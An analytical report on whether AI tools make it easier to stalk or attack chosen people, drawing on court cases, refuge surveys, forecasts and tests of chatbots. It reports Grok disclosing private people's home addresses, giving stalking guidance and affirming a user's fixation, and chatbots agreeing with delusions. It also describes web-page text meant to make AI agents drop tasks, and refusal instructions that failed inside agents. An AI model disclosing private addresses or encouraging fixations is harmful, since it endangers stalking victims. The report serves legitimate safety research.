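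This tendency arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A chatbot also has only the user's account, so a stalker who believes that a woman has wronged him, or secretly loves him, can present that belief as fact and get advice that takes it for granted. However, the experiments measured attitudes after a short conversation, and the participants were having ordinary disputes, so the results are weak evidence about months of stalking.

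Coincidence could explain many of the known cases. Court Watch cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's figures from late 2025, that about 560,000 people a week exchange messages with ChatGPT that may indicate mania or psychosis. Very few of them can be attacking anyone, or the violence would be obvious. If each of the roughly 3.4 million Americans stalked in 2019 had a different stalker, and only one stalker in ten used a chatbot, 340,000 stalkers would have chat histories even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's behaviour. A few alarming transcripts are therefore not enough to tell whether chatbots have a large effect or none.

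Even a small effect would matter because encouragement acts on *a*, the share of people with the intent who decide to act. Raising *a* from 5% to 6% in the first group of the worked example would raise the number injured from 6 to 7.2, about as much as the better search tool did. But only ten more people in every thousand would decide to act, far too few to detect from court cases. A chatbot that firmly told users to leave somebody alone might lower *a* by a similar amount.

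Confiding in a chatbot could do harm even if the chatbot doesn't encourage the attack. Most attackers in the Secret Service's study had hinted at their plans beforehand, usually to people they knew. A relative who hears such a hint can warn the target or the police. If the attacker tells a chatbot instead, only the company that runs it can notice.

### Fake images, impersonation and face search

AI has played a clearer part where stalkers used it to make abusive material. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) describes a man who cyberstalked former partners and used AI to generate obscene material. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing "digital forgeries", an offence Congress created in 2025 to cover fake intimate images. He already knew his former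 partners, so AI had no obvious part in finding them. It made abusing them easier, though somebody skilled at editing photographs could have made such images by hand, more slowly.

In 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty after harassing a university professor for seven years. Among other things, he gave her personal details to chatbots that posed as her, held sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her home. He had also set up fake accounts in her name, so he didn't need chatbots to impersonate her, but they could hold many conversations without him. This kind of impersonation is dangerous because it can bring strangers to a victim's home while the stalker stays away.

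Stalkers can cause similar damage without any AI. In December 2025 a jury convicted a US Navy officer of cyberstalking his former wife and her boyfriend. He sent emails with false allegations to get her fired and tried to have her and their children evicted, according to MyMCMedia's *Silver Spring naval officer sentenced for cyberstalking* (2026). He also repeatedly made false reports to child protection services. The Department of Justice's *Navy Commander Sentenced for Federal Cyberstalking* (2026) gives his sentence as 41 months, close to that of the man in Pittsburgh. He relied on knowledge of her job, home and children that he had from the marriage.

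Court cases are a poor source of evidence on the use of face search, because victims cannot detect it. The clearest known success against a person in hiding came from journalism. In 2023 a researcher working with a German podcast searched for a member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group, who had lived underground for about 30 years. Using old photographs and a public face search engine, he quickly found recent pictures of her in a Berlin cultural group, where she used another name. Police arrested her in February 2024 and said a separate tip had led them to her.

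The fugitive had every reason to be careful and had avoided the police for decades. If a violent former partner found someone through a face search and had no other way of finding her, the search would count as necessary. One success is not enough to estimate how often such searches fail.

### What ordinary abuse looks like

Prosecutions that make the news are a small and unusual sample. Surveys of people who work with victims give a better picture of everyday abuse, which mainly involves older, simpler technology. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports on a pilot study in which 175 workers in German women's refuges and advice centres said that 51% of their consultations involved abusive use of technology.

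In 90% of the cases involving technology, the abuser had got into the victim's devices or online accounts. About a quarter of those cases involved a messaging account that the abuser had linked to his own computer, and more than 15% involved a social media account. More than one consultation in five concerned location monitoring, mostly with small tracking tags like those people attach to keys. Abusers used smart-home devices in only 3.2% of cases.

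At these rates, about 510 of every 1,000 consultations would involve technology, and about 460 would involve access to the victim's own devices or accounts. A partner rarely needs skill to get such access and can often pick up the phone while its owner is asleep, which a chatbot does not make any easier.

Trackers matter most for people the worked example treats as hard to find. The survey's researchers, who advise refuges on digital abuse, warn that tracking tags can reveal a refuge's secret address. Someone who has left a violent partner may therefore be in more immediate danger from a tag or a shared account than from an AI agent searching the web.

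The German police give a much lower figure, with the internet playing a part in about 13% of recorded partner violence. The police count reported offences, while the survey covers conversations with people who had sought help. Police statistics may also not count unlocking a partner's phone with a familiar passcode as using the internet to commit a crime.

The survey is small and relies on workers' memories, and people who go to a refuge or an advice centre have probably suffered worse abuse than most victims. The researchers think it misses cases, because shame keeps some victims silent and workers recognise digital abuse only if they know what to ask about.

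Schwarzbeck's list of location and access methods doesn't include face search or chatbots. That is weak evidence that abusers don't use them, because a victim is far more likely to notice a tracking tag in a bag or a strange device listed on an account than either of these. The survey is much better evidence of how common the simple methods are.

### What the record misses

Most stalking never reaches a court. Only 29% of American stalking victims in 2019 reported it to the police, according to Morgan and Truman. Schwarzbeck cites a German study suggesting that victims report only about 5% of acts of partner violence. Prosecuted cases tend to involve many victims, explicit threats or extreme violence, so they are unlikely to include a stalker who quietly looks up a former partner's new address.

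Investigators also miss evidence of how suspects used technology in the cases they handle. Police have little reason to check every search on a suspect's phone when messages and witnesses already prove the offence, and a guilty plea usually ends the inquiry. The Minnesota attacker's use of people-search sites was confirmed only because lawyers went through the facts with him at the plea hearing.

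Chat records can be incomplete too. The estate in the Connecticut case says OpenAI refused to hand over the full conversations. According to the Chinese technology news report *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), when OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI in 2026, the file that reached the local police contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, nobody reading the file could tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or urged him to get help.

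These gaps make the use of technology look rarer than it is, and so does the time it takes to complete a case. The Pittsburgh man was sentenced 11 months after his offences ended in November 2025. Most completed cases therefore predate the agents that researchers tested in 2026. An attacker using one of those agents today might not appear in a public court file until 2027 or later.

Press interest distorts the record in the opposite direction. Court Watch put ChatGPT in its headline about the Pittsburgh indictment, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has an entry for the case. WPXI's local report of the sentencing does not mention ChatGPT. A reader who followed only AI news would know about this case but probably not about the naval officer who did comparable harm with emails. The number of published AI cases therefore reflects journalists' interests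 as much as stalkers' use of AI.

The grades below cover seven cases and are based on what courts, prosecutors, journalists and the attackers have publicly disclosed. Evidence from a phone or a full chat history could change any of them.

| Case | Technology's part in finding the victim | Technology's other part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota legislators, 2025 | Helpful: people-search sites | Absent | Admission in court; FBI affidavit |
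| Eleven women in five states, 2025 | Absent | Present but not needed: chatbot encouragement, possibly helpful | Guilty plea; defendant's own account of the chatbot |
| Former partners, sentenced 2026 | Absent | Helpful: AI-generated images | Guilty plea |
| Massachusetts professor, plea 2025 | Absent | Helpful: chatbots posing as the victim | Guilty plea |
| Naval officer's former wife, convicted 2025 | Absent | Absent | Jury verdict |
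| Connecticut mother, 2025 | Absent | Possibly helpful: chatbot agreed with delusions | Published conversations; lawsuit |
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Absent | Present but not needed: chatbot encouragement | Messages and sentencing remarks |

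## How much the danger has grown, and what experts expect

Seven cases are too few to show whether attacks on specific people are becoming more common. The national counts of threats and stalking are not much better evidence, because changes in how agencies count may explain part of the latest rises. The counts also don't separate people who used an AI tool from people who did not.

Claims about how much AI has raised the danger therefore depend on beliefs about what stops attackers. Some analysts argue that with cheaper tools, more of the people who already want to hurt someone will succeed. Others argue that intent, nerve and access limit attacks, so better information changes little.

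### The argument from cheaper tools

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) made the best-known case that cheaper tools will produce more attacks. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, campaign groups and AI developers.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that, unless defences improve, more people will be able to carry out familiar attacks, existing attackers will be able to attack more often, and some people who were previously not worth the effort of attacking will become targets. They reason that a trained AI system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and can do it many more times with more computing power or more copies. Software also spreads quickly, because other researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks.

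The claim about cost has held up well for finding people. An agent can now research a named person for a few dollars, whereas Amy Boyer's killer paid $204 and waited 41 days. But cheaper searching leads to more attacks only if the difficulty of searching is holding back people who already want to attack. Brundage and colleagues mostly assume such people exist. Many stalkers may fit that description, since surveys find millions of stalking victims a year, but probably few would-be killers of public figures do, since the Secret Service's researchers found only 83 attackers and near-attackers in almost half a century.

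Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to make people more willing to attack. Someone who kills with a handgun has to be present and see the victim, while an autonomous weapon would let the killer stay away and perhaps remain anonymous. They point out that even military drone operators, who see their targets only on a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

This part of the argument is weaker. The operators' trauma shows that killing from a distance still distresses people who have to watch, but it doesn't show that distance makes anyone start killing. Many of the attackers in the Secret Service's study wanted attention or believed they had a special relationship with the target, and anonymity wouldn't help them. Anonymity would be more useful to a hired killer, who wants to get paid and get away.

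### The argument from intent, nerve and access

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a calmer view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Much of what a chatbot can explain is already online, so AI's main effect is to organise the information faster and tailor it to the person asking.

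CSIS also stresses that violence is difficult. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and AI cannot remove these obstacles. CSIS therefore predicts "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), a study of the Islamic State and AI by Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, gives a reason to think that information has limits. It draws on research that separates explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because the fighting had killed so many of its skilled engineers.

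The line between these kinds of knowledge may be moving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Such advice can replace some practical experience, but it is much less clear that it can replace the nerve needed to carry out an attack.

The argument fits some attacks on specific people better than others. Terrorists often attack a crowd or a symbolic building, which anyone can find. Someone who wants to kill one particular person may lack only the address, and shooting an unguarded person at their own door takes little organisation or training. Rebecca Schaeffer's killer had looked for other celebrities but couldn't find them, and as far as anyone knows, he did not lack the nerve to attack them.

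CSIS suggests that AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism may be radicalisation, because chatbots can act as companions that confirm a user's grievances. If lack of intent is what stops most potential attackers, a tool that strengthens intent could matter more than one that finds addresses. Byman and Subrahmanian add that most isolated people never become terrorists, and the evidence that chatbots push people towards violence is still thin.

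### Where the two arguments differ

| Condition for an attack | Argument from cheaper tools | Argument from intent, nerve and access | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to harm someone | Takes this largely for granted | Few people want to attack, and AI mostly reinforces existing grievances | Chatbots have agreed with some attackers' beliefs, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Deciding to act | Distance and anonymity make people more willing | Most people with a grievance never act | Unmeasured, and many past attackers wanted attention |
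| Finding the person | A search costs a few dollars | Attackers mostly know where the target is, or can look it up | Both are right, about different victims |
| Getting within reach | Drones and robots can pass guards | Security and police work still stop attackers | Armed groups have flown drones past guards, but there is little evidence about lone actors |
| Causing injury | Automatic aiming replaces skill | Untrained people often fail | No confirmed case of automatic aiming at a chosen person by a lone actor or small group |

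Much of the disagreement arises because the arguments apply to different victims. Easier searching matters mainly for people who rely on being hard to find.

The arguments still conflict over how many people want to harm someone and would do so but give up because they can't find the target. If there are many, easier searching will noticeably increase attacks. Even if there are few and the increase is small, the people they are looking for will be in much greater danger. Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Byman and Subrahmanian estimate how many such people there are.

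### The minister and the cleaning robot

Brundage and colleagues illustrated their argument with an imagined assassination. A robot of the same model as a German ministry's cleaning robots enters the building and works alongside them until its software recognises the finance minister. It then moves towards her and explodes, killing her and wounding staff. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid in cash, and have no other leads.

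No attack like this has come to light. The closest real cases are the drone attacks on the Venezuelan president, six months after the report appeared, and on the Iraqi prime minister. Both attacks used machines to get around guards, as the imagined killer did, but there is no sign that software picked out the target.

The scenario was not a prediction, and Brundage and colleagues warned that some of their scenarios might never happen. They considered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. They also wrote that free software for face detection and navigation was already easy to find, but more than eight years later it is still hard to recognise a particular person from a moving machine. The availability of the parts was therefore a poor guide to when anyone would put them together.

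They also pointed out that even with better software, an attacker still needs explosives as well as the robot. Developed countries control explosive materials reasonably well, and security services often discover plots when somebody tries to obtain them.

One broader forecast has been more accurate. In 2018 the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* summarised the report as forecasting rapid growth in the misuse of drones over the next decade. The hundreds of explosive-drone attacks in Colombia in 2026 fit that forecast, though cheap aircraft and experienced pilots explain more of the growth than AI does.

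Miles Brundage, the lead author, was "particularly worried" about automated cyberattacks and autonomous drones used for terror, according to BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech*. Of the two, automated cyberattacks came first. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion. A cyberattack needs no explosives or flight tests, and the attacker never has to go near the victim.

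The 2018 report's list of physical threats covers terrorists, swarms of robots and weapons that need less skill. It omits stalkers and violent former partners, although they make up far more of the people who pursue a chosen victim than terrorists do.

### What current assessments expect

Current assessments are mostly about terrorism, and their predictions about attacks on one chosen person are indirect. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the more likely ones, such as propaganda and help with planning, only moderately worse. They add that small gains can accumulate into large effects.

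Broekaert and Clarke criticise both alarm and complacency, and past forecasts have erred in both directions. Analysts have discussed terrorists using driverless cars to deliver explosives since at least 2015, but this has not happened. Analysts dismissed the threat from small drones because they assumed terrorists would try to copy large American military aircraft, and the United States could easily shoot those copies down. The Islamic State instead adapted cheap consumer drones.

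The two researchers consider it "almost certain" that more people inspired by the Islamic State will ask chatbots for personal advice on planning attacks. They are probably right, but such requests, like stalkers' chat histories, would not show that chatbots make a difference. Brundage and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they compared AI with electricity and computer networks, which criminals use because everybody does.

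Known cases are also a poor measure of how often attackers use these tools. Many foiled plots never become public, as Broekaert and Clarke point out, and the public ones can be hard to interpret. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT conversations included violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot. Investigators in India reportedly wrote that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had learned about making a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT, according to CSIS, but he might have managed with the videos alone.

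Bengio and colleagues published a survey in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. Its chapters on malicious use cover fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none is about physical attacks on individuals. This omission doesn't mean they consider the risk small, because they focus on dangers from the most advanced systems and say that the survey is not exhaustive. They do discuss sexual deepfakes in abusive relationships, and note that there is no good data on how common AI-enabled crimes are, partly because embarrassed or frightened victims don't report them.

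British intelligence describes a growing terrorist threat from people acting alone or in small numbers. Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, called the risk from terrorism "huge" in a speech on 16 October 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025). Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* reports that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage plots since the start of 2020, and that investigators now deal mostly with individuals and small groups. Such attackers have the most to gain from AI that does the work of several people. But the shift toward them does not show whether they use AI, and the 19 plots include attacks on any kind of target.

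Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, are more alarmed. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (September 2026) reports their warning that people have already used AI to plan deadly attacks in the United States and that the response to drones lags well behind the threat. The trouble with the counter-drone equipment at Butler supports the warning about drones. The warning about planning is harder to weigh without knowing what the attackers could have done without AI.

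Forecasters have given stalking less attention. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, government, police and business spent two days rating possible AI-enabled crimes by harm, profit, feasibility and how hard they would be to stop. They rated AI-assisted stalking among the crimes of least concern because they thought it could do extreme damage to individuals but could not operate at scale. That reasoning is weaker now that an agent can cheaply research a long list of people. The chatbots that posed as a Massachusetts professor also kept up a harassment campaign without their user's constant attention. Following someone or waiting outside their house still takes a stalker's own time.

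### Why the forecasts are hard to test

Neither CSIS nor Broekaert and Clarke give a numerical probability for attacks on chosen individuals. Bengio and colleagues quote numerical forecasts on other subjects, including a median expert estimate that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. That forecast can be checked by metering electricity, but no similar measurement would settle whether AI will make it easier to attack a chosen person.

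A better question would name an event, a deadline and who decides whether the event happened. For example, forecasters could be asked whether a court or police force in the EU will confirm, before the end of 2028, that a drone used software to recognise the particular person it injured. They could give a probability for that, and others could score them afterwards.

Even then, past data would help very little. Nobody has confirmed such an attack by a lone actor or small group in the nearly nine years since the 2018 report. If these attacks happened at random about once every three years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record therefore makes frequent attacks very unlikely but is quite consistent with rare ones. The technology has also improved, so the early years are a poor guide to the next few.

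Attacks on prominent people have happened often enough to count, but too rarely to reveal a modest change. Suppose they happen at an average rate of A per year before a new tool appears and B per year afterwards. A rough formula gives the number of years of records needed on each side:

years ≈ 7.84 × (A + B) / (B − A)²

The Secret Service's researchers counted about 1.5 attacks and near-lethal approaches a year. If a tool doubled that rate to 3, detecting the change would take about 16 years of records before it and another 16 after. If the rate rose by 20%, to 1.8, it would take nearly 290 years of records on each side. These estimates assume the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

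Stalking is common enough for a survey to pick up small changes within a year or two, but the survey cannot show what caused them. Reporting habits, the economy, social media and the questionnaire may all change at the same time as AI tools. Researchers also lack a comparison group, because almost everyone in a country gets access to a new chatbot at once.

### What an uplift study would compare

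An uplift study would avoid some of these problems by measuring the effect directly. Bengio and colleagues define it as a systematic comparison of how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline, such as internet access alone. To study targeting, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to search with or without an AI tool, then give both groups the same people to find and the same time limit. The difference in success rates would be the uplift for that task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an AI tool may already be better searchers.

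The researchers would need separate results for people who are easy and hard to find, and for searchers who do and don't know the person.

Existing experiments do not measure how well an attacker using software would do. Those by Chen and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues compared software with people working without it. A person using software can follow up its leads and catch some of its mistakes, but may also trust it when it is wrong.

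The number of participants needed depends on how much the tool changes the success rate. If p is the rate without the tool and q the rate with it, the usual approximation is:

people in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

In the invented example of attackers who mostly know where their target is, a tool raised the share who found the person from 80% to 95%. A study with about 72 people in each group could detect that increase. The chance of injuring the target rose only from 12% to about 14%, which would take about 3,500 would-be attackers in each group to detect.

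Researchers cannot run a study that gives people who intend violence a better tool and counts the injuries. A study that ended once the searcher found the person would still have serious problems. The people being searched for would have to consent, and someone hiding from a violent partner cannot safely volunteer. Searchers who made mistakes would identify strangers who never agreed to take part. The study would also teach its participants how to find people, and publishing its full methods would teach readers the same.

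Bengio and colleagues describe similar limits on research into biological and chemical weapons, where treaties and national security laws add legal risks. Researchers in that field often use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as making a medicine. A study of targeting might similarly ask participants to find a volunteer who has agreed to hide, or an invented person whose traces the researchers have planted online. Participants would give their answers to the researchers and never approach anyone. A volunteer would probably hide less carefully than someone in fear, so the results would tend to exaggerate the danger to people who are really hiding.

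The results would also go out of date quickly. Early uplift studies on biological weapons found little or no effect, but a later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless substitute tasks. Better models probably explain part of the change, but the early studies were also small and may have had unrepresentative participants, so some of it may come from better research.

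### Evidence that researchers could collect now

National surveys could provide useful evidence without an experiment by asking stalking victims how the stalker found them and whether anyone traced them after a move. If search tools are helping stalkers find people, the share of victims traced after moving should rise well before the total number of victims does, because most stalkers never needed to search.

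Police could also examine phones in a random sample of stalking cases, not just those where they need more proof. That would show how often offenders use face search or chatbots, which current case files cannot show. But it would be intrusive, and would need the owner's consent or clear legal authority.

Neither method would show what offenders could have done without the tool. Researchers could ask convicted stalkers whom they had looked for and failed to find, and how hard they had tried. Some would lie, and interviews in prison would miss the people whose behaviour a better search tool is most likely to change, those who gave up searching and never committed an offence.

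## How AI models handle requests to find someone

If a chatbot helps, some people who would once have given up searching for someone could succeed. In a person-locating request, a user asks an AI system where a particular person lives, works or can be found. A refusal occurs when the model declines a request because its developer trained it to, or when a filter around the model blocks the exchange.

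In the published tests, most leading chatbots refused plain requests for a private person's home address, but xAI's Grok usually answered them. Models also refused much less reliably when they searched as part of other software.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Companies begin with a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the product, and they can close the account of anyone who breaks it. OpenAI also publishes a specification of how its models should answer. Neither document by itself changes how a model answers.

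Developers train the model to follow the rule by collecting requests it should decline, along with harmless ones that look similar, and adjusting the model until it usually answers each kind in the way they want. The trained model follows the rule fairly consistently, but it can still fail in unfamiliar circumstances. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification.

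A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the request before the main model answers it or checks the answer before the user sees it. It scores the text and blocks anything above a threshold. As with face recognition, a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Software can easily spot a street address in an answer, but wedding invitations and business letters contain addresses too.

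Limits on search tools matter because a model without web access knows little about most private people. The tool's operator decides which websites it can open and could exclude people-search sites. Wen and Li blocked a forum in this way to keep their test fair. This doesn't require judging the user's motives, but a person's address may also appear on sites that remain open.

A model that reads images could be used for face search if its developer let it name the people in them. When OpenAI added image reading to ChatGPT in 2023, it trained the model to decline requests to identify people and reported that it did so more than 98% of the time. But a restriction on faces does not stop a model from recognising a house or a street, which can reveal where somebody is.

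Several safeguards are safer than one, though perhaps by less than it seems. If a model's training and a separate filter each miss one harmful request in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes are probably related, because both depend on the same words. A stalker's request that gets past the model because it looks ordinary is likely to get past the filter too.

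### What the companies' rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without permission. They also forbid building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and identifying people in public places remotely and in real time. Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval to use its services for their work.

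OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) says a model should not give out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online", and businesses that build products on the model can't switch this rule off. In one example, a user wants to phone a mayor, and the model should give the office number but not a personal one. In another, a user who wants to propose a partnership asks for the contact details of everyone at a company, including home addresses. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest a better approach. OpenAI makes an exception for documents that users supply, such as a school's alumni directory, because the users already have the information.

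Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids tracking a person's location, movements or online activity without consent. Customers also may not "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity", or compile dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The policy allows journalism and consensual tracking, unless they serve one of the forbidden purposes. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the text is dated 12 November 2026.

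Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Grok's maker, which now operates as SpaceXSI, forbids "stalking, doxing, or phishing" in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from 14 August. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, often a home address, against their will.

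These rules require different kinds of judgement. OpenAI's specification depends mostly on the type of information, so a model can often apply it without knowing who is asking. Google's rule depends on whether the target consented. Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on the user's purpose. This leaves room for a reporter investigating an anonymous harasser, but purpose is very hard to check during a conversation. A usage policy can rely on purpose more easily than a filter can, because the company may also apply the policy later, when it knows more about what the customer did.

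### What Grok gave away

In December 2025, the technology news site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses (Dupré, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*).

| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
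| Details of somebody else | About 12 |
| A refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34 rather than 33, so either one name is counted in two rows or the "dozen" in the article was approximate. Fourteen of the 33 names (42%) led to a current home or a workplace. The sample was small, and Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the names. Even if they were a random sample of private people, the true rate for current home addresses could be from about 17% to 47%.

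Grok gave details of the wrong person about as often as it gave the right home address. That puts people who share a target's name at risk if the attacker doesn't know the target. Somebody who knows the target could often pick out the right entry, because Grok tended to list several people with similar names and ask for more information. It also gave telephone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives, although Dupré had asked only for an address.

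Much of this information was already for sale. Dupré accepts that Grok may only have been searching publicly available databases, but found it unusually good at combining them with workplace websites, social media and school records. In *Dear Chatbots* (2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, Justin Sherman points out that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses. Grok probably gave users only modest uplift over a people-search site, mainly by saving them time and effort. Excluding such sites from its search tool would have prevented some of the disclosures, however users worded their requests.

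xAI had described its safeguards only weeks before. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added "a new and more robust input filter model". But Dupré found that the latest card did not list stalking, or requests for personal information, among the harmful requests. The terms of service did forbid violating a person's privacy. So xAI had a rule for its customers, but its chatbot did not follow it. The company did not reply to Futurism.

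The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the disclosures in a monitor of AI incidents. Its *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) is an AI-generated summary of others' reporting, so it does not independently confirm the disclosures.

Futurism's numbers are a year old, and newer versions of Grok may behave differently. xAI has since published more evaluations, but its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not list finding people among its tests of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve good or harmful ends. Those tests cover weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The August 2026 policy's explicit ban on stalking and doxing is welcome, but the earlier privacy rule did not stop the disclosures.

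A few days after the address test, Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* on requests that sounded like a stalker's. Grok answered them in detail, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted them and in some cases urged the user to seek mental health care. In one exchange, Grok declined to help the user meet an athlete at home, then supplied information about the house anyway. Counting such replies as refusals would overstate how much a model withholds. In another exchange, Grok accepted the user's claim to be in a relationship with a world-famous singer and later suggested places to find her. An answer like that could strengthen a fixation and help someone act on it.

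### When the chatbot answers in public

Grok also replies to posts on the social network X, where everybody can read the answer. On 29 November 2025 a well-known internet personality posted a picture of his front lawn that showed no address. Another user asked where it was, and Grok replied with what appeared to be the street address. When Wilkins wrote about it for Futurism, the reply was still online and X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views. Street-level photographs suggested that the address was right. If it was wrong, Grok had shown a stranger's address to the same audience.

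In February 2026, Grok disclosed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, according to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. She wrote on X that her legal name had become public only through Grok, and that other AI tools had since spread her details across the internet. This is her own account, and Grok may well have found the name in an obscure record, but that obscurity had protected her for over a decade.

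SpaceXSI can change Grok after such a disclosure, but it can't recall the copies. Chen and colleagues describe similar incidents in which AI search services kept showing compiled profiles, including telephone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported these problems to the platforms, only one indicated that it intended to address them.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) do not cover Grok on X, where users agree to X's terms instead. X bars users from posting other people's home addresses without permission, so a person who posted the same addresses as Grok could have lost their account.

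### How other chatbots answered

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple requests from Dupré for addresses, citing privacy. Dupré doesn't say how many names Futurism tried on them, so the test shows a clear difference in behaviour but not the chatbots' error rates.

In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused. But the question named nobody, so there was no address to disclose, which makes it a weaker test than Futurism's. Sherman's test shows what the companies trained their chatbots to say about the topic.

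Sherman also asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else such information might be found. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT listed general categories and intermediaries such as lawyers, courts and licensed investigators, and named brokers only when Sherman asked for them. Sherman considers ChatGPT's answer slightly better because each extra step deters some people, but acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would also lead a violent person to these sites.

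Home addresses remain on sale whether or not a chatbot mentions them. Sherman accuses chatbot companies of helping to keep them on sale by lobbying for the right to copy anything they consider publicly available, a right that data brokers also depend on. Sherman hopes the companies will improve their chatbots' answers but doesn't expect them to change this position, because they need the same right to train their models.

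Outsiders may find it harder to repeat such tests because OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberate attempts to get past its safeguards. A reporter who asks a chatbot for a consenting colleague's address might break OpenAI's rule, depending on how the company interprets it. The rule is understandable where a test could produce instructions for a weapon, but nearly everything the public knows about how Grok handles addresses comes from testers xAI did not invite.

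### Refusals inside a research agent

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often models refused to profile the 30 researchers in their first study. In one part of the test, five models without web access had refusal rates from 0% to 97%, and three of them refused at least 70% of the time. None of the ordinary chatbots refused when they could search the web.

The high refusal rates without search probably protected nobody, because the models had no reliable knowledge of the targets and almost all the details they did give were wrong. Chen and colleagues may also have counted some admissions of ignorance as refusals. With search, the best ordinary chatbot was right about 71% of the time and refused none of the 30 requests.

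Refusals also depended on the product around the model. The same model refused requests about 21 of the 30 targets without web access, all 30 in its developer's own research product and only one in the researchers' agent. A model that refuses consistently in one product can therefore comply in another, so tests of a chatbot's public website do not show how the underlying model behaves in software that other people have built on it.

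Chen and colleagues then tried to make their own agent refuse. They gave four models a standing instruction to decline tasks that invaded privacy, and tested it at four stages of the agent's work. The instruction stopped nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage, and about 7% of attempts in the other. The researchers counted garbled output as well as refusals as successes for the instruction, so these figures, if anything, overstate its effect.

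Researchers also tested a defence that targets can use themselves, which is to put text on their own web pages to mislead an AI system reading them. The text either tells the system to drop its task or gives it invented facts. Across four models and three versions of this defence, the best success rate was 0.23%. This matters to victims as well as companies, because hidden text on a personal website might make someone feel safer than they are.

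The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recognise such a task more often. Chen and colleagues tested only a written instruction, not retraining, a separate filter or restrictions on the search tool, so their results are not evidence that those measures would fail.

### The same words from five people

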